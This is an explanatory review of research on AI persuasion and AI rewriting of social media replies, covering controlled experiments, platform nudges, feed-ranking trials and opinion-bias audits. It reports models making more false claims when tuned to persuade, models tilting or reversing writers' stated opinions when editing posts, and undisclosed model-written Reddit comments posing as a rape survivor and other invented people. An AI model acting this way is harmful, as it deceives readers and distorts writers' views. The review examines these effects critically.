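The experiments that varied a chatbot's tone found no clear effect on people's positions, at least when people were defending their own views. Something else must explain why chatbots persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues looked for other explanations in three experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In all, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

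Each model followed one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points on average. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction. Two psychological techniques did significantly worse than the plain instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and invites people to talk about their own experience.

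Deep canvassing is similar to receptiveness, so its poor result is further evidence against the idea that a considerate manner changes minds. The researchers point out that it may work better for people than for machines, perhaps because listeners doubt that an AI cares about them. They also didn't vary tone while keeping the facts the same. A model that uses its messages to ask about someone's experience has less room for evidence, which alone could make it less persuasive.

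Instructions that led models to make more factual claims also tended to make them more persuasive. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. So if a model is rewriting a reply to a length limit, as GPT-4 was in Kambhatla and colleagues' study, and cuts evidence to make room for an acknowledgement, the rewrite might be more pleasant to read but less persuasive.

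The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The researchers also trained a scoring program to choose whichever of a model's possible replies seemed most persuasive. In openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

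The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. So someone trying to correct the climate denier can be accurate without being less persuasive, but a developer who trains a model only to persuade could end up with one that often gets facts wrong.

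A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the original change in their views. This fits with the lasting effect Walter found on Ukraine.

Walter's data also support the idea that information matters. People who said they had learned something new, or who trusted the source, moved further towards the middle, while enjoying the conversation made no difference once Walter controlled for learning and trust. But within the AI chats about immigration, people who received more arguments moved less. Too many arguments may make a chatbot less persuasive. It may equally be that stubborn participants kept objecting and so drew more arguments. The number of arguments was not assigned at random, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

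Another possibility is that a message persuades because it is tailored to its reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this in May 2024 in two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and the other on schools. GPT-4 delivered its case in one of four ways:

- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to what the person had said about themselves;
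- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

The researchers expected these four approaches to be increasingly persuasive in that order. All four shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the single generic message. Motivational interviewing, the gentlest of the four, had no clear advantage either. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added about 0.4 points.

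Unlike Argyle and colleagues, however, they found that GPT-4o moved people more in conversation (about 9 points) than with a 200-word message (6.1 points). For someone writing a single online reply, the more relevant finding is that one plain message can change some minds without any knowledge of the reader.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports on debates between 900 people and either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. The paper is sometimes cited as evidence that tailoring is powerful, but this comparison with humans doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. That would require comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information.

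Argyle and colleagues changed people's attitudes, but these changes had weaker and inconsistent effects on democratic reciprocity. In their earlier chats about gun regulation, by contrast, help with rewording increased reciprocity but did not change anyone's views any further. Together, the two projects suggest that arguments mainly affect issue polarisation, while considerate wording mainly affects how people regard one another.

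Evidence that politeness itself persuades is harder to interpret. A 2025 study in *Nature* of chatbots that campaigned for election candidates examined only the correlation between politeness and persuasion. A chatbot may well be more polite to someone who is already friendly and willing to listen, so a correlation wouldn't show that politeness caused the persuasion.

Some researchers have also used language models in place of human readers. In one simulation, an aggressive sentence cut the model agents' opinion change from 0.23 to 0.06. This is weak evidence about people, because a model can reproduce the common belief that rudeness never persuades even if it is false. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found no such effect in human readers, and the models that Feroz and Kunst tested wrongly predicted that milder headlines would persuade readers.

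### Knowing that the source is a machine

Most of these participants knew they were arguing with an AI, which may have made them easier to persuade. Lu, Tormala and colleagues found that people can be more open to opposing messages when they come from an AI. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people were less afraid of being judged by a chatbot than by another person.

This openness probably depends on people believing that the chatbot is unbiased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people that a model was biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. Most of the effect remained, so the arguments must have had some influence even on people who had reason to distrust their source. General attitudes to AI seem to matter less. In Hruschka and Appel's second experiment, the chatbot moderated the positions of people who were sceptical of AI about as much as those of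 people who liked it.

People's goodwill towards a receptive chatbot also carries over only partly to other people. Compared with the unreceptive chatbot, the receptive chatbot that asked questions made participants 1.35 standard deviations more willing to talk to the same AI again, but only 0.29 standard deviations more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them.

### What does not carry over to an edited human reply

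When a model edits one person's reply to another, the addressee is dealing with a human opponent. If the disagreement is political, the addressee will usually suspect bias from the start, whereas in the chatbot experiments a warning had to create that suspicion. The reply may still improve the addressee's opinion of its writer. A human writer has an advantage over a chatbot here, because any goodwill goes directly to a person and doesn't have to transfer from a machine. None of these experiments tested what happens to that goodwill if the addressee learns that a model supplied the considerate wording.

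A chatbot can also introduce its own evidence, whereas a model that rewrites a reply has to work with what the writer said. The climate denier's reply contains no evidence, so a faithful rewrite wouldn't either. If the model added evidence, it would be making a case the writer hadn't made, and the writer would be responsible for any inaccuracies of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues found.

Chatbots are also consistent. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot stayed receptive for six messages or more, however stubborn the participant was. A person who accepts one receptive rewrite may write the next reply without help and in anger, which would give the recipient good reason to doubt that the first reply was sincere.

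The counterarguments in Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment are the closest match to an edited reply, since each was a single message from a supposed social media user. But that user was imaginary, and the participants had no history with them and no audience to impress. Unlike the people in the covert experiment on Reddit, the participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and it asked each of them for an answer. On a real thread, the climate commenter could read even a considerate reply and not respond.

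## Field experiments on live platforms

Nobody seems to have published a trial that offers receptive rewrites to a random half of a live site's users and compares the replies each half receives. Researchers would need such a trial to learn how receptive rewriting affects real threads. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) comes close with an experiment in which GPT-4.1 suggested humbler versions of people's comments, but it used a test site rather than a live one.

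Part of the reason is that large platforms rarely let outside researchers change how they work, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains. The companies run many experiments themselves but seldom disclose them, so a company may have tested receptive rewriting and kept the result private. Open platforms such as Bluesky make an independent trial more practical, because outsiders can build their own apps for reading and posting. A researcher could add a rewriter to such an app and switch it on for randomly chosen users.

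The neighbourhood site Nextdoor had long shown a "Kindness Reminder" to people about to post something hurtful, and in 2023 it began adding a more constructive version of the post written by a language model. According to Nextdoor (2024), 26 percent of the people who saw the model's version adopted it. Writers in the gun-regulation chats accepted two thirds of offers, but they were taking part in a study.

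Nextdoor also reports that 36 percent of people who saw either kind of reminder edited or withheld their comment, the same share it reported for 2022, before it introduced the model's rewrites. The rewrites may have improved what people posted, but there is no sign that they made more people reconsider. The company credits the two reminders together with a 15 percent reduction in content that broke its rules, but does not explain in its announcement what it compared. None of these figures measures how readers reacted to the rewritten comments.

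### Asking writers to think again

The best evidence about intervening while people are writing a post comes from a large randomised experiment that Twitter ran in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, report the results in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022).

Software flagged English replies that were likely to contain threats, harassment or personal attacks. Half of the 219,052 users who wrote such a reply saw a prompt that displayed their text and asked whether they wanted to review it before posting. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The other half saw no prompt. In an earlier test, human annotators judged 95 percent of the replies the software flagged to be toxic.

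Over six weeks, users who saw prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4 percent fewer than the control group's 6.20. They sent as many replies overall as the control group, so the prompts didn't discourage them from joining conversations.

Writers sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were worse. Some writers had merely hidden a swear word behind asterisks. Only about 8 percent of prompted replies went out in a less offensive form.

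A rewriter could plausibly improve on this. Many writers were willing to edit but didn't write anything kinder, and a ready-made alternative might have saved them the effort. The rewriter would probably do less for the writers who used asterisks, since they seem to have wanted to keep the insult.

The prompt also reached only a minority of offensive replies, partly because Twitter showed each person no more than two prompts a day. On average, users in the prompted group wrote about two replies that qualified for a prompt but sent nearly six offensive replies. Users cancelled 11 percent of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share after that, as they got used to it.

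Still, the prompt seems to have affected what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 4.3 percent fewer users wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9 percent fewer wrote a fifth.

Other people's answers to flagged replies were also very slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9 percent in the prompted group and 3.1 percent in the control group. This doesn't prove that softening a reply leads to kinder answers, because writers in the prompted group had also cancelled some of their replies. If those were the replies most likely to provoke people, the share of offensive answers would have fallen even if softer wording made no difference.

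Kernell and Noh (2026), in *The AI Referee*, found a change in the same direction on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source. Among more than 39 million comments, the share of uncivil ones fell after the site introduced automated flagging. They compared comments from before and after flagging began, so other events at the time could have contributed to the fall.

### Talking to people who have posted something toxic

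Twitter's prompt took writers a few seconds, whereas Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried a whole conversation, held after people had posted toxic comments. They approached the moderators of 58 Reddit communities, and seven communities agreed to take part, the largest with 37 million members. The researchers then invited people to an unpaid chat with a bot about how they behaved online. Those invited had written comments that the moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic.

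Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited 7,393 people, and 893 (12 percent) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no chat. The others had 553 conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, typically with three messages from each side.

At first the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. It then explained what was wrong with the comment, told a story to illustrate the point or appealed to the community's rules. Many participants became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. The researchers therefore gave later participants a more casual chatbot, which asked what makes an online conversation productive or invited them to discuss something they had done online and weren't proud of. Hostile conversations fell from 29 to 11 percent, and conversations in which people reflected on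 their behaviour rose from 12 to 34 percent. But a smaller share of people accepted the gentler invitation, 9 percent instead of 20, so those who talked to the later chatbot may have been more willing to begin with.

Some of the conversations went remarkably well, with people admitting that they had behaved badly, asking the chatbot how to put their views constructively and thanking it for the advice. Others objected to the whole idea, and one accused the chatbot of enforcing "namby-pamby speech patterns". Some users would surely make the same complaint about a tool that rewrites replies to be more receptive.

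None of this measurably changed how people behaved. In the four weeks after the removed comment, those who had talked to a chatbot didn't differ significantly from the control group in the average toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic or the chance that moderators would remove another. They also posted as much as before. The comparison is fair because the control group had also volunteered, but with 893 people it could only have detected a fairly large effect and would very probably have missed a 6 percent reduction like Twitter's.

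Foote and colleagues suggest that participants may have told the chatbot what they thought they were expected to say, or may have been sincere but failed to follow through. Many already knew that their comments were toxic. People who had been more toxic beforehand also had more hostile conversations with the chatbot. If people know their comments are toxic but post them in anger anyway, helping them while they type seems more promising than talking to them afterwards.

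Friendly public replies to insults have not clearly worked either. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) used automated Reddit accounts to reply to people who had insulted someone. The experiment ran in 2019 and 2020, and the researchers wrote all 35 possible replies themselves. Some apologised for the tense situation, some told people to stop fighting, and some expressed appreciation, as in "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language".

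People who received a reply were as likely to post another insult in the following week as people who received none. The study's abstract nevertheless describes automated replies as effective and appreciative ones as the most effective. In the detailed results, appreciative replies were associated with fewer insults among people who had often insulted others before, but with more insults among everyone else. Only 269 people received an appreciative reply, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so either pattern could be due to chance.

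These replies are also a poor imitation of receptiveness. A receptive reply would engage with what the person had said, but these thank people for their opinions and then scold them, without addressing anything they wrote.

### Changing which posts people see

A platform can make a discussion more civil without changing anyone's words by moving civil posts up the page. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in a six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. They recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts before they appeared on screen. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives.

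| Ranking | What it did | Fall in affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | 0.042 |
| Add News | Inserted news from credible sources across the political spectrum | 0.044 |
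| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. They found no significant effect on empathy with the other party or on support for partisan violence.

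The ranking that produced the figure of 0.042 moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down, so the figure can't be credited to bridging posts alone. Moving bridging posts up without moving toxic posts down had no significant effect. But the two rankings didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that moving toxic posts down caused the effect.

Bridging also differs slightly from receptiveness. The bridging classifiers reward reasoning, whereas the receptiveness algorithm very slightly penalises words such as "because". A well-argued but blunt comment could therefore move up the page despite a low receptiveness score.

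Ranking and rewriting also give readers different information. If a site moved "But climate change isn't real folks!" below a politer denial, the commenter would first see a reply that its author really had written politely, and would correctly learn that some people who deny climate change can discuss it courteously. If a model rewrote the blunt reply instead, the commenter might form the same impression of someone who had shown no such courtesy. Ranking can't distort what a writer meant, but it reduces the blunt writer's audience. Rewriting keeps the writer's place in the thread, and it can help even when nobody has posted a civil reply for the site to promote.

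What people read seems to influence what they write. McCrosky, Stalinski and two colleagues (2025) randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and the users' own posts became less toxic. The experiment involved 742 users (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). If a rewriter softened hostile posts, people who read them might also write less toxic posts, even if they never used the rewriter themselves.

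People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, so making replies more receptive might have the same drawback for platforms. In the ranking experiment, however, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more minutes a day on X.

Neither experiment tested whether comments persuade onlookers. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied the comments beneath a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million Americans. Opposing comments increased reactions, further comments and clicks by 15 to 43 percent compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation.

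Donati and Song varied which side the comments took but did not vary their tone. A receptive rewrite of an opposing comment still opposes the post, so it may well sway onlookers too. It is unknown whether a climate denier would win over more onlookers by sounding considerate.

### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich measured persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million members, without telling anyone there. People in the community post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, even partly, they award it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted comments written by language models and did not disclose this. *Can AI Change Your View*, a short abstract, describes the experiment.

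For each post, a model wrote 16 possible comments, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content, and the software waited at least ten minutes before posting so the account would seem human. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
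|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post and the writer's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community Aligned | The post, with a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments, for comparison | | 3% | 2–3% |

Another model inferred the personal traits from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. The personalised comments did about as well as the generic ones, which is consistent with the controlled experiments in which tailoring added little or nothing.

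The researchers conclude that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between conditions, because they didn't randomly assign posts to human or machine comments. The human figure covers everyone who answered a post directly, including people who made little effort, and a popular post may attract dozens of human comments that compete for a delta. But the generic and personalised comments also outperformed about 96 percent of the forum's most successful human commenters, so a weak human baseline can't fully explain the gap.

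The researchers also discarded more than half of their data, excluding 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on that were later deleted. Comments on the remaining 478 posts earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned one, the models' success rate would have been between 6 and 7 percent, still above the human rate.

The researchers wrote in the abstract that the University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study and that they would inform the community afterwards. After they did, the moderators announced the experiment to the forum in April 2025, pointed out that its rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and complained to the university. They reported that some accounts had posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer condemned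 the experiment and announced legal demands. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review of such studies. The researchers then decided not to publish their full results.

The deception matters ethically, and it also makes the results harder to interpret. A story from a supposed survivor can persuade because readers believe it happened, so users may have awarded some of the deltas for invented experiences rather than good arguments. Without the full paper, we can't tell how many comments used such stories or how persuasive the other comments were. Some users may also have had suspicions and kept quiet, but the abstract treats the lack of voiced suspicion as a sign that people couldn't recognise the machine's comments.

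The experiment shows that people on a live forum will publicly credit a machine-written argument with changing their minds. But these people had asked for counterarguments, and the researchers didn't compare receptive comments with blunt ones.

### Why effects are smaller in the field

The fairest comparison between field and controlled experiments uses the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties. Stray and colleagues cite a review of attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly in single sessions, that narrowed this gap by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. Their own rankings narrowed it by 1.5 points. An earlier experiment on X, in which researchers moved hostile political posts down the feed for ten days, narrowed it by 2.1 points.

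Much larger figures from controlled studies often measure a different outcome. Isley and colleagues, for example, found that rewriting human comments raised their receptiveness by 2.7 standard deviations. This is a hundred times the effect of the rankings on affective polarisation, but it measures a change in the text, which may have little effect on readers' feelings.

The choice of comparison matters too. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot produced 0.55 standard deviations more warmth than a deliberately unreceptive one. In the field, the comparison is with whatever people would otherwise have read, much of which is civil. Hruschka and Appel also asked about an individual opponent, whereas Stray and colleagues asked about a whole party.

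Participants in controlled chat experiments also have to read and answer each considerate message, usually for payment, and then rate the other side within minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore any post. The browser extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual rankings on their phones.

Field experiments can also underestimate the effect of changing a platform for everyone. The extension changed what each participant saw but not what their friends saw, and it gave writers no new reason to be constructive. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, though nobody has tested this.

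The benefit of rewriting may depend most on how often writers accept the suggestions. Across all the gun-regulation chats, where writers accepted two thirds of them, the people they wrote to gained about 3.5 points in conversation quality and 2.2 in democratic reciprocity. If writers accepted only 26 percent, as on Nextdoor, and the benefit shrank in proportion, the gains would be about 1.4 and 0.9 points. The gains could be larger on threads more hostile than those chats.

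## What rewriting changes besides tone

A writer who accepts a model's rewrite also accepts any changes unrelated to tone. Some are easy to spot, as when GPT-4 reversed the meaning of a Reddit reply, but a slight shift in the strength of an opinion is much harder to notice. If a model shifts many people's posts towards the same side of an issue, it creates a directional bias that no reader could detect from a single post.

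### Which way models push an opinion

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues looked for this bias by giving nine language models tweets to improve and single-sentence arguments to turn into posts. Together the texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The researchers told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning, and for the tweets they varied the request, asking for an improved, a more engaging or a more polished version.

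The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, they averaged the embeddings, or numerical representations, of texts already labelled as for and did the same for those labelled as against. A new text's score depended on which average it was closer to. They combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined score was on the correct side for 90 percent of the human arguments and 87 percent of the human tweets.

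The researchers measured bias as the rewritten text's score minus the original's. Polishing might make every post state its view more firmly, which would raise supporters' scores and lower opponents'. They therefore estimated the average change across both sides, so that these effects would largely cancel out and any shift in one direction would remain.

All nine models had directional biases. In a press statement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers report that the models tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to push against atheism and the death penalty. The pattern isn't simply left-wing. Google's Gemma 3 12B made tweets more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A model could do this by making everything sound more upbeat, which would soften criticism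 and strengthen praise.

A model's own statements on a topic don't reliably predict the bias in its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement on each topic, and the opinions in these statements correlated only moderately with the biases in the model's edits (0.41). The models wrote favourable statements about atheism, for example, but their edits tended to make people's tweets less favourable to it. A developer who checks for bias by having a model write about a topic could therefore miss bias in its edits.

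The main analysis left out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, because a writer would be unlikely to post them. The researchers counted these reversals separately. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from arguments turned into posts, and the others from improved tweets.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
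|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0.3% | 11% | 2% |

Some of these reversals are probably scoring errors, but others are clear. One tweet sarcastically called cracking summer ice alarming and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small model, Ministral 3 8B, missed the sarcasm and turned the tweet into a report of new research on thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag #ClimateAction, though the writer hadn't mentioned any research. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer tweets than Gemma did, so newer models may well be more faithful, but on most of these topics its reversals were still mainly in one direction.

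None of these requests was for a receptive post. Making a reply more receptive would also shift its position, because acknowledging the addressee's view and hedging one's own both bring the text closer to the addressee's side. The climate denier's reply would move towards accepting climate change, and a scientist's reply to the denier would move away from it. The general bias would add to the first shift and partly offset the second. A model given the same instruction for both sides could therefore soften one side's replies more than the other's.

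The low rate of contradictions in Kambhatla and colleagues' rewrites doesn't rule this out, because a rewrite can lose much of the original's force without contradicting it. Researchers could test for it by having a model rewrite replies from both sides to be more receptive and comparing how much each side's scores change.

### From edited posts to public opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined what might happen if a model edited posts throughout a social network. They adapted a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it in rounds:

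new opinion = *k* × starting opinion + (1 − *k*) × average of neighbours' edited opinions

Here *k* is stubbornness, the weight that people give to the view they started with. The average counts some neighbours more than others, depending on their influence. In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion *x* like this:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

The AI leaves an opinion of *v* unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards *v*. The closer *m* is to 1, the weaker the pull. If *m* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.7, a person whose opinion is 0.2 appears to their neighbours to hold an opinion of 0.3.

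Suppose the population's average opinion starts at 0.45, slightly against. The first round of editing raises the average opinion that people express to 0.50, so the one-off bias is 0.05. If *k* is 0.3, people move part of the way towards what they have read, and the average opinion they hold rises to 0.485. The AI then edits the next round of posts, which start from this higher average. The average rises to about 0.505, then 0.516, and settles at about 0.53. The lasting shift is 0.08, enough to move the population from slightly against to slightly in favour without anyone making a new argument.

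The final average is the point at which another round would leave it unchanged. Solving for that point gives:

lasting shift = one-off bias × (1 − *k*) / (*k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*))

In the example the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, and that the AI edits everyone's posts.

The network doesn't always amplify the bias. If *k* were 0.6, the multiplier would be about 0.6, and the lasting shift would be smaller than the one-off bias. If people were barely attached to their starting views, the multiplier would approach 5, and the average would be close to the AI's 0.7.

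A receptive rewriter that softened both sides equally would have a *v* of 0.5. In the same example, the one-off bias would be only 0.01 and the lasting shift less than 0.02. The average would hardly change, but people on both sides would move towards the middle. That would reduce issue polarisation, but only because people had read milder opinions than their neighbours had written.

In a more realistic test, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions about abortion on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with an editing pattern estimated from Gemma's rewrites. The lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That was the highest result from many combinations of how stubborn people were and how many started out in favour. In every combination, 60 percent of users had the AI edit every post for 100 rounds. The researchers also assigned starting opinions at random, whereas real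 users often follow people who agree with them. Because 8.9 is a ratio, the shift could be modest if the one-off bias was very small.

The model also assumes that people always move towards the opinions they read. In the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, Republicans who followed an account with opposing views moved further away from those views, which cannot happen in this model. The researchers simulated changes in opinion and didn't measure any real person's opinion, although the title of the press statement says that AI can manipulate opinion "at scale". The evidence that language models tilt posts is much stronger than the evidence that the tilt would spread.

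### How one instruction can set the direction

The company that deploys a model can also influence the direction of its bias. X has a feature called "Explain this post", which uses the language model Grok to add context to posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They ran each post five times, and Grok generated three points of context each time, for a total of 1,170 points. GPT-5.4 then classified each point as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

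For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's points supported the writer's stance and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the writer's stance and 4 percent opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. One guideline is to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Adding it to the other three raised the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it the remaining bias was not statistically significant. No other guideline significantly increased both biases they measured, which were supporting pro-life posts more often and contradicting pro-choice posts more often.

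The audit covered one topic, using posts from 2016, so it doesn't show how the feature treats other arguments. But the instruction doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect. An instruction to "find common ground" could be just as uneven if a model concedes points more readily to one side. Grok's bias was also the opposite of Gemma's, which shifted tweets towards supporting abortion. Auditors therefore need to test the finished feature with its actual instructions, as well as the model behind it.

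### The writer that readers imagine

Readers judge the writer of a text as well as its argument. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI help changes these judgements. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals and, for each proposal, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the rating, the list or the full paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them.

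Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

The AI's versions changed how readers saw the writers. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier, and their paragraphs seemed 23 points more informative. The odds that readers would place a writer in a higher band of education were 5.3 times as high, and readers also thought the writers were richer. These figures exclude paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own, so they reflect text that people might really have sent.

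The changes were smaller when the AI started from a full paragraph, as a rewriter does. Across 20 of the ratings, the average change was about 5 or 6 points when the AI rewrote or improved a paragraph, compared with 10.5 when it started from only a numerical rating.

These assistants were not designed to make replies more receptive, and they made writers seem very slightly less open to changing their minds. A rewriter designed to make writers seem more open would probably still cause some of the other changes. "But climate change isn't real folks!" reads like a quick remark by someone who hasn't thought about it much. If onlookers thought a careful, educated person had written the reworded version, they might give the same false claim more weight.

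Writers disliked some of these effects when Röttger and colleagues described them. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their views seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. The researchers then warned a new group about such effects before they edited and chose their paragraphs. The warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Review by the writer therefore seems to be a weak safeguard, even when the writer has been warned.

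Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity. The researchers had more success when they trained programs on the readers' ratings, had the AI produce several versions of each reply, and used the programs to choose the one predicted to distort the writer's stance least. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's version only 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent, perhaps because the method also made them seem less clear and confident. A company that judges its rewriter by how often users accept the results would have little reason to adopt this method.

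In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In one experiment, 802 new readers could each give some of 20 pence to a paragraph's author. The researchers told them that the amount would triple and the author might return a share, so giving more indicated more trust. Readers gave 1.6 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.5 pence where the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot and 0.6 pence where it had changed them little.

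In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points more than human ones on a 100-point scale. Paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions little had no significant advantage, so a faithful rewrite may gain its writer little extra trust or influence. However, part of the larger advantage where impressions changed more may come from comparing good writing with bad, because the AI had generally changed impressions most where the person's own paragraph was weak.

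### What writers go on to say

A model can also influence what people write for themselves. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. A tool based on GPT-3 had offered to continue their text whenever they paused for about two seconds, and the researchers had set it up to argue for one side. The paper also analyses 1,291 writing sessions from a similar earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that such a tool can change the opinions people hold afterwards.

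Bhat and colleagues describe what they call reactive writing. A suggestion interrupts people while they are still thinking, and they start judging whether they agree with it instead of working out what they want to say. If they accept it, they add their own examples and wording but usually keep its main idea. One participant, who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so it still influenced what they wrote about. Most participants nevertheless felt in control, since they could delete anything they didn't like.

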